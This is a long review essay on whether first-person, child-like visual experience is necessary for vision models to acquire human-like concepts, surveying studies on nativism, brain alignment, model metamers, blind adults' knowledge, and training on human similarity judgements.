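Aw and colleagues describe their Zero-shot World Model, which learned to follow motion and find objects from children's video, as a form of "architectural nativism". The network's design, learning rule and readouts are fixed in advance, but it learns everything it represents about the world from experience. They suggest that in a child, the readouts might be neural circuits specified by evolution. They see the model's success as a challenge to strong nativist accounts, in which infants also inherit many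 concepts.

They add that a fixed scaffold like this is compact enough for the genome to encode. The human genome has about three billion letters with four possibilities each, or at most six billion bits, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. The genome is therefore too small to list the strength of every connection, but it could specify a short procedure.

A defender of core knowledge could accept nearly all of this and still claim to be right. The readout for finding objects treats whatever moves together as one object, which is very close to Spelke's principle that an object moves as a connected whole. The benchmark for this ability is even called SpelkeBench. An infant with such a circuit would be born with a procedure for dividing the world into objects, and it is hard to say why that shouldn't count as having a concept of an object. The argument about the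 genome doesn't settle this, because "whatever moves together is one thing" is also a very short instruction.

The reply is strong, but it doesn't make learning unnecessary. The readout contains no information about which surfaces will move together, and it did much worse on a network that had learned from the same video in a less suitable way. If the circuit is innate, the infant inherits a question to ask about any scene, but she still needs experience to answer it. Aw and colleagues also allow that children might learn the readouts during development, in which case less would be innate, but their model doesn't show how children could do so.

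The model also covers only part of what Spelke and Carey claim. It processes just two moments at a time, so it can't represent a box that stays hidden behind a screen, which the infants in the 1985 experiment apparently could do. The model therefore doesn't address some of the most impressive evidence for core knowledge.

### What each account fails to explain

Newborns follow face-like patterns in their first hour, and people born blind have a face-selective area in the visual cortex, so visual experience can't account for everything. Blind people can learn about faces through touch and hearing, but that doesn't explain why the same patch of cortex represents faces in both blind and sighted people. That patch must differ from the surrounding cortex before much learning takes place, most likely in its connections.

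A strong nativist account has the opposite difficulty with categories that evolution could not have anticipated. Besides the reading area, *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* cites adults who had looked at Pokémon characters intensively as children and whose visual cortex responded distinctively to them. The monkeys without face patches are harder to interpret, because an innate area might develop normally and then decay without use. But such decay can't explain how cortex comes to represent a category that is only a few decades old.

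The results from the two-month-olds and from the infants who saw the rod as one object don't clearly favor either account, since both groups were old enough to have learned a good deal. Comparable brain scans from the first days of life would help far more than better scans at two months. For now, the best evidence for an innate contribution is for preferences and connections that direct learning. The work of Ullman and of Aw suggests that a few rules about which events to learn from, and how to use the results, could be just as important. If so, a network that fails to learn a child's concepts from a child's views may be missing a few of these preferences, connections or rules rather than a store of knowledge.

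## Do models share human concepts only when their views are human-like?

Vision models trained on photographs and video from the web are good candidates for refuting the claim that human-like views are necessary for human-like concepts. Web images lack the first-person structure of human experience, the continuous stream that a moving body produces, so researchers can use these models to test whether that structure is necessary. But people took most of the pictures, so they share some of the content of human experience, such as cups, dogs and faces, and some of its framing. Testing whether human content or framing is necessary requires images that people hardly ever see.

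### Training on cells and satellites

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a DINOv3 network from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three had the same design and length of training.

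The researchers then compared the networks with brain recordings from people looking at ordinary pictures. Eight people were scanned with fMRI, and four others were recorded with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with very precise timing. The first of three measures was the brain encoding score. The second tested whether the network's early layers best predicted activity near the primary visual cortex, and later layers activity in more distant areas. The third tested whether early layers best predicted the earliest brain responses, and later layers the later responses.

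The network trained on photographs scored significantly higher on all three measures. It predicted the primary visual cortex and a region of prefrontal cortex better than the other two. But training also raised the scores of the satellite and cell networks, so a network must be able to learn some of what makes it resemble the brain from almost any structured image.

Raugel and colleagues suggest that training on photographs worked best because photographs reflect what brains are exposed to. A less interesting explanation is that the photographs resembled the test images. The satellite network was trained without any pictures taken from the ground, but the researchers measured its responses to thousands of them. Recording people's brain activity while they look at satellite images would help separate these explanations, because the photograph network would then be tested on images unlike those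 it was trained on.

Even as the researchers interpret it, the result concerns what the photographs show and how they are framed. The photographs came from Instagram, street views and ImageNet, and none of the three networks received a continuous first-person stream. If a network that has only seen rooftops has no useful grouping for cups, that is probably because it has never seen one.

### Which photographs

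If content matters, an image collection that reflects what people care about should produce more human-like representations than one built as an engineering test. ImageNet's usual thousand categories include 120 dog breeds but none for people. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built ecoset as an alternative. They chose its categories from concrete nouns that are common in film and television subtitles, including "man", "woman" and "child".

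They trained two network designs on each collection, ten times per design, and compared the trained networks with brain scans using representational similarity analysis. In higher visual areas, ecoset's advantage in the networks' final layers was up to 17 percentage points of the explainable variance. For people's judgements of how similar objects are, the advantage was 6 to 7 points. It remained when the researchers matched the collections on number of categories and images. They call the gains modest, which seems right.

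Ecoset changes the things and labels a network is trained on, but its pictures are still web photographs, so it provides evidence about content but not about viewpoint.

Other comparisons make even the effect of content uncertain. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, trained networks without labels on collections of objects, scenes, faces, or a mixture. Compared with training on ImageNet, the change in correlation with brain responses averaged less than 0.044. A network that had seen only close-up faces was clearly worse at matching responses to objects in different orientations. Yet on a set of 72 household objects, it matched the most advanced visual region they studied about as well as the ImageNet network did. This may not mean that content hardly matters, because the main networks explained only about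 a third of the explainable variance in that region, and the two may have been equally poor matches. A network trained on SAYCam's recordings from children didn't account for the missing variance either.

Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*. They compared 224 models and found that training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted brain responses, while models with very different designs and objectives scored about the same. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the largest of several effects can still be small. Conwell and colleagues also found that models with clearly different representations could achieve similarly high scores, and they suspect that the usual fitting methods are too flexible.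 If so, these methods could hide real effects of training images. Mehrer and colleagues did no fitting, which may partly explain why they found a clearer difference.

Training on photographs that are closer to daily life doesn't reliably bring models closer to primate vision. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* reports that networks trained on ImageNet's million or so pictures predicted neurons in the primate visual system better than networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images or on 400 million pictures with captions. The training tasks probably differed too. But ImageNet, with its 120 dog breeds, is less like daily life than the other collections, so it should have done worse if resemblance to daily life mattered most.

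### How web-trained models do on human tests

Brain scores test for human-like concepts only indirectly, so it helps to look at what people do. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked them to decide, as fast as they could, whether both dots were on the same object. Response time measures how hard the grouping is. People were faster when the dots were on one object, and slower when an object's internal boundaries or differently textured parts lay between them.

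The researchers trained a small network to predict the answer from each model's representations of the two dotted places. Using DINOv3's representations, the network answered 91.9% of the 1,020 test trials correctly, while the students averaged 90%. It scored 70.6% using those of a model with DINOv3's design trained on ImageNet's labels. DINOv3 also predicted the students' reaction times best, and its predictions reproduced both the advantage for dots on one object and the slowing as those dots moved apart.

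None of the nine models in this comparison learned from first-person video, so people's way of dividing a scene into objects can't depend entirely on such video. But the models had human help at the last step, because the researchers trained the small network on about 30,000 examples that used object outlines drawn by people, and trained another version on the students' own reaction times. DINOv3 also predicted reaction times less accurately than the consistency among the students would allow.

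Finding the edges of a cup is a different ability from knowing what belongs with cups. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested the second ability with odd-one-out choices, using 1.46 million responses to pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would match a third of the choices, and because people don't always agree, no model could match more than about 67.2%.

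Larger networks did no better on this test than smaller ones, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). The training objective and the training data mattered much more. Among models trained to match two altered copies of an image, those also trained to separate different images, such as SimCLR, agreed with people more. The best models overall were trained on captioned images or on a private Google collection of about three billion images. After the researchers reweighted the features to fit human choices, these models matched 60% to 61.5% of choices on new objects, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the maximum.

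Someone who thinks human-like visual experience is necessary could point to the missing fifth. The score differed little across captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images would close the gap. First-person experience might close it, but so might other kinds of supervision, or a more flexible way of reading the representations, which the researchers say they didn't try. A statistical model fitted directly to people's choices reached only 64%, so no one has shown how to close more than about three or four points of the gap.

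In the same study, networks trained on ecoset agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did, the opposite of Mehrer's result. Mehrer and colleagues used a different test, in which participants arranged 92 objects by similarity, and ecoset's advantage was greatest for relations involving animals and people. The later test covered 1,854 kinds of object, so it may favor the finer distinctions that networks learn from ImageNet's labels.

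The effect of model size also varies between tests. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) measured how well 86 representations predicted people's choices as they learned new tasks. All but one did better than chance, and larger models predicted the choices better. These scores had a strong negative correlation with scores on a test of whether models agree with people about which parts of a picture are important, so a model can evidently be more human-like on one test and less so on another.

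### Replacing web video with children's video

Aw and colleagues found that training on BabyView's recordings of children lowered models' brain scores. They used scans of people and recordings from macaques to compare networks trained on BabyView with the same designs trained on their standard data. In higher visual areas, the score fell by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, the video model that predicts hidden regions, and by 2.1% and 1.5% for two sizes of the researchers' own Zero-shot World Model. If first-person structure were necessary for brain-like representations, training on BabyView should have raised these scores.

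Aw and colleagues see the smaller loss as a strength of their method, but part of the difference between 10.4% and 2% could come from how much each model's training data was reduced. V-JEPA 2 normally learns from more than a million hours of video, over a thousand times as much as BabyView contains. If the standard data for the Zero-shot World Model was its 7,000 hours of varied video, its training data was cut by only seven eighths.

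The test pictures were again photographs, which may favour models trained on similar images. This objection applies equally to Raugel's satellite network. Even so, child video doesn't have the advantage it would have if human-like visual experience were strictly necessary for human-like concepts. The Zero-shot World Model does nearly as well with child video as without it.

To isolate first-person structure, researchers would have to hold content and framing fixed. They could film the same rooms at the same moments with a camera on a child's head and cameras on the walls. They would then crop both recordings so that the same objects appear equally often and at the same size, and train identical networks on each. Shuffling the head camera's frames would remove continuity but keep the child's viewpoint. In a simulated house, researchers could also send a camera to the same places without anyone's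 intentions guiding it. The tests should use pictures that resemble neither recording, such as computer-generated objects, and compare how the networks and people group them.

The experiment would also have to vary the amount of training. If first-person structure helps but isn't necessary, the wall-camera network should catch up when it gets more video. If first-person structure is necessary, that network should level off short of human agreement no matter how much video it gets. Ego-Exo4D has suitable paired videos of skilled activities, filmed simultaneously from a head-worn camera and from surrounding cameras. However, the camera wearers are not children, and people placed the surrounding cameras to show the activity well.

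### Would any good learner find the same concepts?

Some researchers expect the viewpoint to make little difference in the end, because the world favours certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls one version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A room contains an enormous number of air molecules, but predicting its effects on things outside takes little more than the temperature and pressure. He thinks most systems are like this. A small summary of the details is enough to predict a system's effects at a distance, and a wide range of learners will discover roughly the same summaries. If "cup" is such a summary, a learner could reach it from Instagram posts, or from footage recorded by a camera on a wall or on a child's forehead.

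In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) make the related claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied data. They treat pictures and text as different projections of that reality, like the shadows of real things that prisoners see in Plato's allegory. Their main evidence is that larger vision models and larger language models represent items as similar in increasingly matching ways, even though the vision models receive only pictures and the language models only text.

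The agreement was still low in absolute terms. Huh and colleagues measured how many nearest neighbours two models share, and the best pair scored about 0.16 out of 1. They acknowledge they don't know whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They also derive what an ideal contrastive learner would converge to. In a simplified world where each observation corresponds to exactly one event, the similarity that the learner gives two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ is

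$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together in time, $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is large when two things occur together more often than chance would predict.

This formula seems to weaken the case for convergence across viewpoints, because its probabilities depend on the observer. Suppose cups and spoons each appear in 5% of a child's moments, and both appear in 2%. They occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is 2.08. In a photograph collection where each appears in 1% of pictures and both in 0.02%, the ratio is two and the logarithm is 0.69. Two perfect learners with unlimited data could each reach the correct value for their own stream and still disagree about how similar cups and spoons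 are. The theory predicts agreement only between learners whose experience has the same pattern of co-occurrence. More varied data may bring those patterns closer together, but any sample of reality still depends on a choice of views.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides the best evidence for convergence in vision. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions shared across networks were the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

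That finding fits the view that networks can arrive at similar representations in different ways. It also shows how little the brain measure requires, since ten dimensions can hardly capture everything people know about the difference between a beaker and a vase. Networks could converge on a coarse map of the visual world and still differ in all the details.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what representation models supposedly share, and that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. It adds that the apparent agreement between two models may depend on the pictures researchers use to compare them, as well as on the models. Agreement among models would not by itself make them human-like, since most have learned from the same sort of photographs.

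### Pictures that only the model recognises

All these comparisons use pictures that somebody selected. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) searched a much larger space of images for disagreements. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. A model metamer is a picture that a network can't distinguish from some natural picture, although the two may look nothing alike to a person.

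To make one, the researchers chose a natural picture $x$ and a layer of the network. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to find a new picture $x'$ that minimised

$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

where $f$ gives the layer's responses. They accepted the result only if the responses matched very closely and the network gave both pictures the same label. Then they asked people to say what the new picture showed.

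People could usually recognise metamers made from a network's early layers. Metamers made from late layers mostly looked to them like noise or meaningless texture, even though the network responded to each one as it did to a natural image, such as a photograph of a cup. This was true of networks trained with labels, self-supervised networks such as SimCLR, and models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Much of what each network had learned to ignore was therefore specific to that network.

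This is the strongest evidence against the idea that web-trained models already share human concepts. A grouping that includes both cups and fields of static differs from the human one, however well the two agree on photographs. A supporter of convergence could answer that the world never produces such static, so no learner has had reason to exclude it. The shared-content theorem has the same limit, because it covers only images that the assumed process can generate. But people exclude the static anyway, and an AI system's concepts may matter most in cases its training never covered.

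The metamer study doesn't test whether human-like views would solve the problem, because its networks learned mainly from photographs and it makes no comparison with child video. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on pictures slightly altered to fool it, did make the metamers more recognisable. Children don't have that experience, so at least some of the missing human-like invariance can come from something other than first-person views.

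### What people born blind know about appearance

Studying what blind people know is the obvious way to test whether people need visual experience to form concepts of how things look. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) compared 20 people born blind with sighted people in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. Among other tasks, participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

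In a study by Kim and colleagues, the pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted participants suggested that the blind participants often inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal has a reason to think it has fur. If blind people simply remembered what sighted people told them, they should know most about the features that are easiest to describe. But the groups disagreed most about colour, the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words.

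A later study by Kim, Bedny and other colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that the exception for colour is narrower than it first seemed. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to name yellow as the colour of a banana. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour more often than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and reasoned similarly about the colours of invented objects. The blind participants sometimes didn't know a particular fact about colour, but they understood what colour depends on.

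So people can acquire much of the human concept of an elephant, including its shape, without ever seeing one. This refutes the claim that a person needs human-like visual experience to form human-like concepts. It is weaker evidence about machines, because someone born blind still has a human brain and first-person, continuous experience of the world through touch and hearing. They also learn from sighted people, through a language whose words already divide the world into human concepts. Captions give a network a little of the same help, which may be one reason models trained with them did so well on the odd-one-out test.

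### Edges, objects and crowns

The evidence varies with the level of representation. Networks don't seem to need human-like views to represent simple features, such as edges, or to tolerate small shifts in their position. Mehrer and colleagues found no consistent difference between ecoset and ImageNet in early visual areas, and Konkle and Alvarez's untrained networks matched those areas about as well as trained ones. Switching V-JEPA 2 to child video lowered its score by only 3.4% in the primary visual cortex, compared with 16.2% in the highest areas tested. However, photographs gave Raugel's network an advantage even in the primary visual cortex, so the right images seem to help. Rats raised on shuffled films show that animals may still need continuity to develop this tolerance, since they have no artificial crops to learn from.

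Object categories depend more on what the learner has seen. The largest of Raugel's networks quickly came to resemble early visual areas but needed far more training to resemble prefrontal areas. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that networks trained on ImageNet develop units selective for faces, scenes and words, although ImageNet is a poor sample of human life. Few units became selective for bodies, perhaps because ImageNet's pictures lack variety in people's poses and interactions. If so, the gap is in what the pictures show, and more photographs could fill it.

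A network may not need examples of every category. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained to predict the responses of human brain areas. When the researchers removed an area's preferred category, such as faces, from the training pictures, the network's units mostly still preferred it. But the brain responses came from people who had seen faces all their lives, so the network could have inherited the effects of their experience. The monkeys that never saw a face could not have inherited such effects this way. To learn object categories, then, a learner probably needs broadly relevant content. Given the results from web-trained models, it is unlikely to also need a first-person stream to agree with people about ordinary pictures. The results with metamers leave open whether it needs one to agree with people about unusual pictures.

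Some groupings depend on more than looks. In Muttenthaler's study, models represented food and animals well but had trouble with sports equipment and royal objects. A crown and a throne don't look alike, and a child who saw both every day would still have to learn what connects them. Models trained on captions or on the very large Google collection did much better with sports objects than others did. For concepts like these, language and broad knowledge seem to matter more than viewpoint, as they do for blind people's understanding of colour.

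The claim that human-like views are necessary might be more plausible for concepts that people learn by acting, such as "within reach", "too heavy to lift" or "about to spill". Odd-one-out choices among photographs of objects and brain responses to still pictures hardly test these concepts.

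## Can first-person video be used to align AI concepts with human ones?

First-person video might be a practical way to teach AI systems human concepts, even if they can learn those concepts without human-like views. For this to work, a system trained on human-like views would have to learn to ignore the changes that people ignore, such as which side of a cup faces them. Ignoring those changes would have to lead it to group things as people do, and sharing people's concepts would have to lead it to apply "put the cups away" to the things the speaker had in mind.

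The claim about invariance has the most support, since continuous views changed what rats, chicks and networks learned. There is much less evidence that invariance leads to shared concepts, because no study described so far shows that a network trained on a child's video groups unfamiliar things as people do. The claim that shared concepts help AI systems understand instructions rests mainly on an argument and a small experiment.

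### Why instructions depend on concepts

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine can't infer what people value without identifying the concepts they use. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane because she doesn't know it is one. If a machine infers her goals as though she knew, it could conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

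They put the argument in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their actions. The method usually assumes that people plan with an accurate picture of how the world works. Let $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the true probabilities of what follows action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\tilde T$ be the probabilities that the person plans with. If the machine ignores the difference, the effect on how well it performs is at most

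$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\bigl\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr\rVert_1$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, nobody can collect more than 10 in total. If the person's picture moves just 5% of the probability from one outcome to another, the last term is 0.1 and the limit is 9. A small conceptual difference could therefore cost nearly everything in the worst case, though the formula doesn't show how often that happens.

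To show that it can happen, Rane and colleagues simulated people who walked through three mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks had pale notches that people could walk through. In two of the mazes, a walker who didn't know about the notches couldn't reach the pink goal, so she went to the yellow one even if she preferred pink. A program that assumed she knew about the notches confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. Another program, which also estimated whether she knew about them, got her preference right. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier cases.

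The experiment supports the claim that understanding people requires knowing their concepts, but the researchers wrote the relevant concept into the program, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. The successful program also had information about the notches when the walker did not, so it could estimate how she saw the maze even though it did not represent the maze that way itself. An AI system might likewise follow instructions well if it had a good model of human concepts, even if its own concepts were different. Such a model could come from first-person video, but it could also come from what people say and choose.

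A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), describes real failures. One classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, a possibility its software didn't allow for. These cases show that a system can use a human label without having the human concept, but not that first-person video would have helped. The classifier needed pictures of wolves without snow, and the car needed examples of people crossing in unexpected places.

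### Does agreement with people help a model learn?

Human-like concepts would be more attractive to developers if they also made models better at learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started with a theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "closer to the cup than to the shoe". If the learner's own sense of similarity reverses each comparison with probability ε, the useful information in each one is

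$$C_\epsilon = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits, and the learner needs $1/C_\epsilon$ times as many comparisons as one that always agrees. That is 1.9 times as many at 10% disagreement and 8.4 times at 30%. At 50%, the comparisons carry no information. At 90%, the number falls back to 1.9 times, because a learner that is nearly always wrong can simply reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts that models with either high or low agreement will learn faster than those in the middle.

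Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The five models that agreed most with people were much better than the rest at learning from few examples. They also correctly classified 59.9% of photographs that tend to fool such models, compared with 10.3% for five models with average agreement and 30.9% for the five with the lowest. The researchers conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

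The theory and data match less closely than they appear to. The theory's low point is at 50% disagreement, but the analysis measured each model's distance from the average model. The results are also correlations, and agreement with people predicted only about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. Still, some of the models that agreed least with people also learned well, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring human-like concepts from good performance.

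### Attempts with video

*Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations* (Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on video makes a network more human-like. The network, VITO, learned to match frames from the same 2.56 seconds of video, with the usual artificial crops and recolouring. It also learned which parts of a frame to weight most. The researchers searched online for clips named after ImageNet's thousand categories, rather than using first-person video, and kept the 1.18 million out of 5 million in which a classifier found the right kind of object.

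They then compared the parts of pictures that VITO weighted most with the parts people mark as important. VITO scored 47.7, slightly above a network trained specifically to match people (45.5) and well above one trained on ImageNet's labels (34.4). These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers read importance from VITO's own weights but had to calculate it differently for the other two. On pictures that can only be recognised by shape, VITO's mistakes also agreed with people's more (0.42) than the label-trained network's did (0.33).

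R3M, a network trained on Ego4D's first-person video and its descriptions, scored only 0.05 on the same test. This is weak evidence against first-person video, because a classifier built on R3M named just 13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and a network that can't recognise most of the objects has little chance of making human-like mistakes about them. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that Ego4D doesn't prepare a network well for ImageNet's variety of categories. VITO's success may likewise owe much to the selected content of its videos, as well as to their continuity.

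A much larger attempt used video closer to human experience. Orhan (2024), in *HVM-1*, combined six collections into 4,971 hours of mostly first-person video, about three quarters of it from Ego4D. He trained networks to fill in hidden parts of short clips, and compared them with a network of the same design trained on 1,330 hours of YouTube clips. These are the accuracies after further training on a few labelled examples of each category:

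| Test | First-person mix | First-person mix, sharper images | YouTube clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with objects | 67.7% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| Actions in YouTube clips | 56.8% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 70.7% | 77.3% | 76.1% |
| Altered photographs | 35.6% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

At the same image resolution, the first-person mix did worse on all four tests despite having nearly four times as many hours. Doubling the resolution closed most of the gap. An hour of YouTube clips is more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, but it provides no evidence that first-person video is especially good training material.

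Learning from continuous video again seemed to help. A network that learned from separate frames of the first-person mix scored 66.5% on ImageNet photographs, about four points below the one that learned from clips, although Orhan cautions that some training settings also differed. Both networks did better than Orhan and colleagues had projected from Sam's recordings, perhaps because the mix includes many people and places. These tests measure how useful the networks' vision is, not whether the networks share human concepts, because none of them makes a comparison with human judgements.

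### Adding the words that children hear

Instructions consist of words, so other researchers have also trained models on the speech in the recordings. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes a framework for this and includes ten tests based on the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for very young children. A model trained from scratch in this framework beat GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, on the mathematical tasks. However, the tests match the age range of the children in the training video, and the comparison can't show whether the child's viewpoint contributed to the result.

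*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of training data more systematically. It used BabyView, Ego4D, instructional videos, and a collection of captioned photographs, roughly matched in the number of frames and utterances. To measure how well the words fitted the pictures, it compared the similarity scores of real pairs with those of shuffled pairs. The result is near 0 if the real pairs can't be told apart from the shuffled ones and near 1 if they easily can.

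Two types of model were trained on each collection. One learns to match pictures with words, as CLIP does, and the other to write captions. The test had about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, and used words from each model's own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Fit between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (children) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
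| Ego4D (adults) | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing about words from first-person video, whether a child or an adult wore the camera. To test whether a poor match between words and images was the cause, Lin and colleagues shuffled the captions on a growing share of the photographs. The matching model scored 66.5% with no captions shuffled, 65.9% with a quarter shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all of them. The captioning model had already fallen to 50.9% with three quarters shuffled.

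How well the words match the images matters, but it may not fully explain the failure on BabyView. The matching model still scored 61.2% when only a quarter of its captions belonged to their pictures, and Tan and colleagues estimate that about an eighth of the utterances in BabyView closely match the view. Those utterances are also shorter than captions, and the video shows the same homes repeatedly. The images may also contribute to the failure. In tests of object recognition without words, the picture networks scored about 51 out of 100 after training on BabyView and about 66 after training on the photographs, although such tests tend to favour networks trained on photographs.

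A useful next step would be to write accurate captions for BabyView's frames and train the same models on them. If they then scored as well as the models trained on photographs, the views would be good enough and the speech would be the problem. Lin and colleagues instead propose methods for handling ordinary speech, such as using gaze and pointing to find what a speaker means, or linking words to things seen a little earlier. They have opened a public competition in which models may learn only from BabyView.

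### Learning from human judgements directly

A more direct method is to ask people which things belong together and train a network on their answers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature*.

Researchers fitted a linear adjustment to a large existing model's representations to make them predict people's odd-one-out choices for pictures from the THINGS collection. The adjusted model matched 61.7% of choices, where the maximum possible was about 66.7%. They then had it pick the odd one out in sets of three ImageNet photographs, generating as many artificial judgements as they wanted, and trained other networks to reproduce these judgements.

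To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out choices at three levels. The ranges below cover networks with different designs and original training:

| Kind of choice | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

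The networks could exceed the agreement among people because the researchers scored them against the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share. The networks improved most on broad distinctions. One network had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after the training it placed them among the other animals.

The gains extended beyond the task the networks were trained on. For the broad choices, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.5. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the networks became more accurate at classifying images from one labelled example per category. Accuracy on photographs that such models often misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are better evidence that human-like representations can help a model learn than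 Sucholutsky and Griffiths' correlations are, because the researchers changed the representations and then measured learning.

The shared-content theorem does not determine how a learner arranges the information it keeps, and human judgements are about that arrangement. Networks trained on web images may already have most of the information they need. If so, a modest correction to how they arrange it would bring their concepts much closer to human ones.

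The correction still takes a lot of human data. Muttenthaler's 2022 study used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices, though Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the original set of judgements as small. Anyone can reuse those choices for a new network. Training on thousands of hours of first-person video has yet to produce a measured gain in agreement with people. The two methods haven't been compared fairly, since the *Nature* study included no network trained on first-person video. It did include networks trained on ecoset, the photographs chosen to reflect everyday life, and these had severe difficulty matching the new judgements.

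Judgements about photographs contain little information about concepts that people learn by acting, such as "within reach". First-person video might help networks learn these concepts, even if it does little to improve a network's concept of a lizard. The researchers didn't test whether their networks still confuse cups with the meaningless patterns that Feather and colleagues created.

### Objections and replies

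Current multimodal models learn many concepts from language, which may leave little for first-person video to add. Rane and colleagues respond that language is vital but not sufficient. In an example they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a speaker of an unknown language points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. They conclude that a system needs to connect words with the senses and with interaction. But watching video alone leaves the word ambiguous, because the rabbit and its parts stay in view together however long the video is.

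Two versions of Google's Gemini, both from 2025 or earlier, did about as well as the better vision models on the new odd-one-out choices, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the networks trained on human judgements. This suggests that learning from language does not fully close the gap between models and humans. Training on human judgements closed much of it without first-person video.

Human-like learning can also reproduce human errors. Young children shown the same amount of liquid in a short glass and a tall one believe that the tall glass holds more, even after watching someone pour it. A system that learned exactly as they do would make the same mistake. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models trained on human data may reflect or amplify social biases, and that human representations don't help with problems such as protein folding. A system could keep a model of human concepts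 for communicating and use better concepts for its work, much as the successful program in the mazes kept its own knowledge of the notches. It would then be important to know which concepts the system was using at a given moment.

First-person video datasets also represent only some people's experience. SAYCam and BabyView follow a few families, most of them highly educated. If many research groups train on the same recordings, their models will share the same gaps. A network might form a narrow concept of a bed or a meal because the recordings show few kinds of either. Similarity judgements don't avoid this problem, since an average over many people may not represent any one of them. But collecting judgements in another country is easier than filming children there for two years.

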